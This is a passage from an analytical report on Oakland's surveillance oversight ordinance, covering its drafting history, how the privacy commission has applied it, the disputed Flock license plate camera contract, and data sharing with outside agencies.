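- The list of exemptions grew from six items to eleven. The additions include police interview room cameras, medical equipment and unmodified mobile phones. An earlier version had treated phones as surveillance technology, which the police said would force thousands of employees, and council members too, to file reports.

### New exceptions

The commission's 2017 draft had no exception for emergencies, although Santa Clara County's law had one. Staff added an exception so that officers could use equipment or information from partners such as the district attorney. The police then asked to extend it to any "other urgent need," and gave the parade for the Warriors, the local basketball team, as an example.

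That phrase could have excused almost anything. The final text replaces it with the much narrower exception for large events.

The exception for evidence from outsiders exists because staff wanted to assure officers that they could accept video from a convenience store without first signing a formal agreement.

Staff also worried about tools already in use. Under the March 2017 draft, if the commission missed its deadline and the council then failed to approve a tool within 60 days, officers had to stop using it. Staff warned in a comment that "legislative inertia" could halt critical investigations, and the January edits would have let officers keep using the tool. The final text still requires officers to stop, but it gives the council four meetings to act.

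### The penalties and the impact report

The final text weakened the penalties more than any other part of the ordinance. It has people whom the city unlawfully surveilled sue the city rather than the employee. This change also removed punitive damages because, as a staff comment noted, cities are not liable for them. Winning plaintiffs may find it easier to collect, since a city can usually pay more than an officer can, but officers do not face the personal financial risk that might have deterred them.

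Staff also replaced the misdemeanor with a range of discipline taken from the Domain Awareness Center policy. The police argued that state and federal law already punished misuse, and that another criminal penalty would have a "chilling effect" on employees and partner agencies. The first argument is stronger for serious abuses, such as illegal wiretapping, than for breaches of the ordinance's own rules, such as using a camera that the council never approved. By March 2018, the bill's official title no longer mentioned penalties (City of Oakland, 2018).

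A less visible change weakened the impact report. The commission's draft required departments to identify any potential effect on civil rights, including harm to particular communities or groups. In the final version, the report must instead address whether the "adopted use policy" adequately protects those rights and whether the tool was used in a discriminatory way. In a January 2018 comment beside the new wording, police objected that no one knew how to measure such an impact.

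A department can now answer the question by citing its own rules, without saying who might be harmed if those rules fail. After the edit, the next item still requires departments to list safeguards against "each such impacts," although the text no longer requires them to list any impacts. The awkward phrase about the adopted policy also appears in the rules for the annual report, so someone may have copied it from there.

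Two late changes strengthened the law. After giving up the power to void old contracts, the drafters added a duty to publish all surveillance contracts, including old ones, as far as the law permits. They also widened whistleblower protection. The 2017 draft protected employees who reported a violation to a city agency, a law enforcement or prosecutor's office, or a council member. The final text protects any lawful disclosure made in good faith, which could include telling a journalist.

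### Adoption and the "strongest" claim

The Public Safety Committee amended the bill again on April 24, 2018. The full council approved it on first reading on May 1 and unanimously on second reading on May 15. In 2017 DeVries had expected Oakland to be the first U.S. city with such a thorough approval process, but because of the delay, Berkeley and Davis acted first. Berkeley based its bill on Oakland's draft and passed it in March 2018. Hofer counted Oakland as the seventh local government with such a law, according to Packet Storm's *Oakland Passes Strongest Surveillance Oversight Law In US*.

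The ACLU, EFF and the city all called the ordinance the strongest of its kind in the country. The ACLU was not a neutral judge, since its Northern California affiliate had helped write the ordinance. ACLU lawyer Matt Cagle said in Gizmodo's *Oakland Passes Nation's Strongest Surveillance Technology Ordinance Yet* that the law stood out because it explicitly prohibited the non-disclosure agreements that vendors had used to keep residents uninformed. The city cited the same ban and the protection for whistleblowers.

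Berkeley's law, *Acquisition and Use of Surveillance Technology*, has a section on whistleblower protection and another on public access to surveillance contracts, so the whistleblower protection in Oakland's ordinance does not set it apart. Oakland's ban on secrecy agreements is better evidence of a difference, because none of Berkeley's section headings mentions such a ban, although Hofer had listed one as a feature of Berkeley's 2017 draft.

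Santa Clara County's law made willful violations a misdemeanor, a penalty that Oakland had just abandoned. But it also gave the county a chance to fix a violation before a lawsuit, while Oakland's ordinance has no such step and guarantees a minimum payment to people whom the city unlawfully surveilled. Oakland could reasonably claim the strongest rules against secrecy and perhaps the strongest rights for residents who sue, but not the strongest penalties for officials who break the law.

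## How the ordinance has worked in practice

The city does not seem to have published a count of the use policies the council has approved, changed or rejected since 2018, or of late annual reports, but the commission's agendas and minutes allow a partial count. Departments generally follow the procedure, though sometimes behind schedule. In the first half of 2026, the commission did not recommend giving up any tool.

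### Reviews and annual reports

The city took years to approve policies for some equipment. The council approved a policy for the police crime laboratory's DNA instruments in December 2020, two months after the commission recommended it but two and a half years after the ordinance passed. It approved a policy for cameras on police aircraft in December 2023. According to a police memo in the commission's June 2026 agenda, staff wrote that policy mainly for a camera on an airplane, which the city has still not bought.

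Reviews of annual reports have also run late. In May 2025 the commission's agenda included police reports on license plate readers and the crime laboratory (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2025). In September the commission still had four others to consider, on CrimeTracer, the gunshot detectors, the phone data extraction tool Cellebrite, and pen registers, which show whom a phone contacts but not what people say (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2025). By then the usual deadline had passed, even with an extension, so either the police filed late or the commission fell behind.

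The next year went better. Reports on the same four subjects were on the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's agenda for April 2, 2026, and six more came up on June 4. The commission backed all ten with few changes. Its clearest intervention concerned CrimeTracer, which was due to shut down that summer. The police had used the annual report to ask to switch to another product, Peregrine. Commissioners struck the request and added that any new vendor would have to comply with the existing use policy.

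Some of these reviews were thin. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's draft minutes for June 4 record no discussion of four of the six reports. Two of those four covered the helicopters' infrared cameras and a set of livestream transmitters, neither of which the police had used in 2025. Commissioners nevertheless found that the benefits of each outweighed its costs. In the infrared report, the police wrote both that nobody had used the cameras and that a check of the year's "activations" had found no improper use. Someone had probably copied the second statement from an earlier year.

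The commission was also short of members. Its June agenda listed five commissioners for nine seats, the minimum for a quorum, so a single absence would have prevented a vote.

Even a brief review can reveal uses that residents would not otherwise hear of. In April 2026 the police asked for footage from several of the Public Works Department's illegal dumping cameras to investigate a fatal hit-and-run. The request appeared on the commission's June agenda because the policy for those cameras requires the city to report such requests.

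### The plan for a larger camera network

The most contested review so far concerned a network of license plate cameras that was already running. In 2024 the California Highway Patrol hired Flock Safety, an Atlanta surveillance company, to install 480 cameras in Oakland and on nearby highways. Oakland's police got access to the data through a three-year agreement with the highway patrol (Oakland North, *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract*, 2025). The council had authorized money for license plate readers in October 2023, and it approved the use policy on July 16, 2024, the month the cameras came online.

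In 2025 the police proposed their own two-year contract with Flock for $2.25 million. Local News Matters reported that under the proposal, the police would keep about 290 license plate readers and add 40 cameras that staff could turn and zoom, in areas such as downtown and Chinatown. Residents and businesses could volunteer their security cameras, and officers could open the live feeds during an investigation. Flock would combine all of this in a cloud system, FlockOS, and hold the data for 30 days.

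The existing policy did not cover private feeds, so the police needed a new one before they could add them, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*. They put a draft on the commission's agenda in May 2025, and it returned in September, along with an item on immigration enforcement and plate data. If the commission's 90-day limit ran from May, the police could have gone to the council without a recommendation by August. They waited until October, when the commission voted 4–2 to recommend that the council not adopt the policy.

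Commissioners Brian Hofer and Sean Everhart resigned soon afterward, citing the commission's and the council's increasing emphasis on mass surveillance. They left after a vote against the police, which suggests they doubted how much such votes mattered.

The police based their case mainly on falling crime. In their presentation, they reported 40 carjackings a month before July 2024 and 24 a month afterward, and 104 homicides in 2023 and 55 in 2025, with the year not yet over. Flock said in a press release that the cameras had contributed to an 11 percent rise in the rate at which police solved violent crimes between August 2024 and February 2025. These figures are consistent with the claim that the cameras help, but they do not separate the cameras' effect from that of other efforts under way at the time, including Ceasefire, a program that offers services to people involved in violence.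 At the November committee hearing, Lieutenant Gabriel Urquiza described a few cases the cameras had helped solve but gave no total.

Supporters also cited a shortage of police. The department had 509 sworn officers, while a study released by the council recommended at least 877. Edward Escobar, founder of a group of residents and businesses that supported the plan, said the cameras were the only help he could see coming. Supporters pointed to the privacy terms as well, and one written comment published by the City of Oakland stressed that the city, rather than Flock, would own the data. Ownership gives the city a legal claim if the company misuses the data, but it does not by itself prevent another agency with access from searching the data.

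Opponents worried most about such searches. The ACLU of Northern California's *Shut Down Flock Safety’s Mass Surveillance Network*, a coalition letter, urged the council to reject both the policy and the contract. In July 2025 a Bay Area news organization had reported that Oakland's data had been used to answer requests from the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Urquiza called the report misleading or false. But he also said that a highway patrol officer with lawful access to the data had fulfilled a request in violation of state law, and that he understood the officer had been disciplined. He denied that the Oakland police had ever shared data directly with an immigration agency. That does not answer the opponents' main objection, because a partner agency can pass on data that the Oakland police would refuse to share.

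A comment to the council, also published by the City of Oakland, claims that seven federal agencies accessed the data for immigration purposes that July. The police department's list of agencies with access includes no federal agencies, but such a list would not show a search that a California officer ran for a federal agency.

Another question was whether the city could trust Flock. Urquiza said the contract would end automatically if the company signed a data-sharing contract with any federal agency. Tracy Rosenberg, by then advocacy director of the citizens' group Oakland Privacy, thought the company's record made such promises hard to believe. Events in nearby Mountain View gave her some support. According to Local News Matters, that city ended its Flock contract after an audit found that federal agencies had been able to access its camera data without the police department's knowledge.

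### The votes, the lawsuit and the unsigned contract

On November 17, 2025, the day before the proposal reached a council committee, Hofer sued the city. He alleged that the police had failed to follow their own rules for keeping Flock data from agencies outside California. The ordinance did not require him to show that a camera had recorded his car.

More than 100 people signed up to speak at the committee meeting, most of them against the contract. The committee split 2–2, with Charlene Wang and Ken Houston in favor and Carroll Fife and Rowena Brown opposed. Oakland North reported that the tie meant the item would not go to the full council, but Houston brought back an amended version, which the council approved 7–1 on December 16. Brown switched to yes, and Fife cast the only vote against.

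The amendments responded to several of the opponents' objections. As summarized in Particle.news' *Oakland Council Approves Two-Year Flock Deal to Expand License-Plate Camera Network*, the council

- banned sharing with immigration authorities, and sharing for other states' investigations of reproductive or gender-related care
- required two officials to approve any new data-sharing arrangement
- ordered independent audits every quarter
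- told staff to invite competing proposals within 18 months

Eight months later, nobody had signed the Flock contract. The Oakland Observer, a local reporter who had been checking with the police since March, confirmed this in the Oakland Review of Books interview *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (August 24, 2026). The license plate readers were still running, and the reporter guessed that the city was relying on its agreement with the highway patrol, which lasts until 2027. The 40 new cameras and the private feeds could not go ahead until the contract was signed.

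The reason for the delay is unclear. The city may be waiting for the outcome of pending litigation, or Flock's terms may not match what it promised the council, but the reporter considered both explanations speculative. If the first is right, Hofer's suit may have slowed the expansion without a court judgment. The delay also weakens the police department's argument that it needed the additions to keep reducing crime, because it has gone without them since the vote.

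### What the 2025 annual report reveals

The police department's report on license plate readers for 2025, its first full year with Flock, gives residents a detailed view of the network. The system produces an alert when a camera reads a plate on a "hot list" of plates that police want to find.

| | July–December 2024 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plate reads | 188,964,975 | 638,747,333 |
| Hot list alerts | 247,024 | 1,099,837 |
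| Arrests | 98 | 162 |
| Guns recovered | 29 | 51 |
| Outside agencies listed as having access | 50 | 68 |

The 638 million figure counts reads rather than cars or people, so one car can be counted many times a day. It includes visitors' cars as well as residents'. The total is about 1.75 million reads a day, or 6,000 for each of the 290 cameras. If reads are deleted after 30 days, the database would hold about 52 million at a time, plus those that police keep longer for investigations.

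Fewer than 2 in 1,000 license plate reads set off an alert. About three-fifths of the alerts were for stolen plates or stolen vehicles, and the department keeps notifications for both types switched off because it does not have enough officers to respond. Investigators can also search the past month's reads for a car seen near a crime, so the number of alerts understates the cameras' value.

Police have recorded few arrests relative to the volume of data collected. They credited the system with helping in 22 arrests for carjacking, 35 for robbery and 19 for murder or manslaughter. Average monthly reads rose by about 70 percent from the second half of 2024 to 2025, while average monthly arrests fell from 16 to between 13 and 14. Falling crime and officers' failure to log every success could explain some of the drop. The report has no estimate of how many of these suspects police would have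 caught without the system.

Several numbers in the report also conflict. A summary lists 174 recovered vehicles, but the breakdown by offense adds up to 25. Police say they located more than 140 vehicles linked to sideshows (illegal street stunt-driving events), which may account for most of the difference, but the report does not explain it. In one place, the report lists 92,326 alerts for felony vehicles in 2025 and 3,779 in 2024, but its total for official hot lists adds up only if 3,779 is the 2025 figure. These look like clerical errors, but they affect the numbers that residents and the council need to judge whether the system works.

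Other required parts are incomplete. The police supplied a table of public comments for and against the cameras instead of the required analysis of how well the use policy protects civil rights. They also reported 16 public records requests, five of them unfinished. Four of the five asked for audits of the network, which could help outsiders check who had searched it.

The department's own audit took a random sample of 500 searches by its officers and dropped four that the software had generated automatically. Of the remaining 496, all named a type of crime and 488 included a report or incident number. This is weaker evidence of proper use than it appears, because Flock's software will not run a search until the officer has chosen a crime from a menu and filled in the number box. The audit did not test whether the car being searched for had anything to do with the case.

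It also covered only the department's own officers. Outside agencies got access by agreeing to three statements, including that they would search only when they had a need and a right to know. Based on that promise, the police treated every later search by those agencies as complying with the policy.

### The regional intelligence center

That reliance on promises had already failed at least once. In the 2025 report, dated April 2026, the police wrote that they were "not aware of any violations or potential violations" of the use policy. The commission endorsed the report on June 4 and found that civil liberties were safeguarded.

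Four weeks later the police gave them a different account. According to draft minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's September agenda, the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center had run 374 searches of Oakland's data between October 2024 and November 2025. Police linked 226 of them to the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The center had also let a third party, the Western States Information Network, run searches on its behalf. The police concluded that some of the searches violated SB 34, the 2015 state law that restricts the sharing of license plate data. They cut off the center's access in November 2025 and later refused the center's request to restore it.

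So the department knew of the problem about five months before it wrote the report. The ordinance requires the department to report potential violations and unauthorized access as well as actual violations, though the department could argue that another agency's breach of state law does not violate Oakland's use policy. On unauthorized access, the police offered only Flock's assurance that nobody had breached its infrastructure. The center is on the 2024 list of agencies with access but not on the 2025 list, although it could search for most of 2025. Perhaps the police drew up the 2025 list after removing the center's access.

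The police deserve credit for finding the searches through an internal audit and acting on them, but they left the episode out of the annual report. The commission responded with a motion that asked for more information in the next annual report but did not revisit its favorable recommendation from June.

### Better rules, extra work or a rubber stamp

Supporters of the process can point to rules that became stricter under public pressure. In 2026 the police replaced the three-statement form with a sharing agreement that the city attorney's office had approved. Agencies must now confirm that they will follow Oakland's list of permitted uses and will not use the data for immigration enforcement. A revised policy, which the commission also backed in June, requires both the city's chief privacy officer and the police department's information technology director to approve new sharing. It adds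 yearly audits of outside agencies' searches, but the draft's sentence on how large those audits must be is incomplete.

The same revision expanded the permitted uses of the cameras. Its 33 permitted reasons for a search include illegal dumping, animal neglect and welfare checks. The policy also requires at least reasonable suspicion for a search, which is hard to apply to a welfare check because police may not suspect anyone of wrongdoing. Commissioners asked for evidence on only one part of the expansion, the sharing of plate data with Public Works and the city attorney in dumping cases.

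There is stronger evidence that the law informs the public. When the eight police reports went to a council committee in July 2026, residents cited the 638 million reads and the new search reasons in comments published by the City of Oakland. The Oakland Observer credited the ordinance for much of what the public knows about the cameras. In a city without such a law, residents might need records requests or lawsuits to get the same facts.

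This information takes staff time to produce. For the plate reader report, employees had to export a year of search logs, check a sample by hand, review training records and sort the outcomes by offense. They also had to write full reports on the two tools nobody had used, which supports the staff's 2017 complaint about paperwork for uncontroversial equipment. The city could shorten reports on unused equipment without losing much. The case for cutting audits is much weaker, because an audit exposed the intelligence center's searches.

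The criticism Hofer and Everhart made on leaving is harder to answer. If the council can approve a system the commission has rejected, and the commission endorses nearly everything else, the process may mainly lend respectability to surveillance officials already want. The 7–1 vote and the ten favorable votes of 2026 support this view. But the commission's opposition was followed by a month of public argument and by conditions that were not in the original proposal. This does not prove that the commission caused the changes, since immigration groups, civil liberties lawyers and more than 100 speakers were also pressing the council.

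The Oakland Office of Inspector General's *Agenda Report* (2026) lists a review of the license plate reader policy among the office's current projects as of June. In September the commission was due to examine the agreement under which Oakland officers work on a joint task force with the ATF, including its information-sharing terms.
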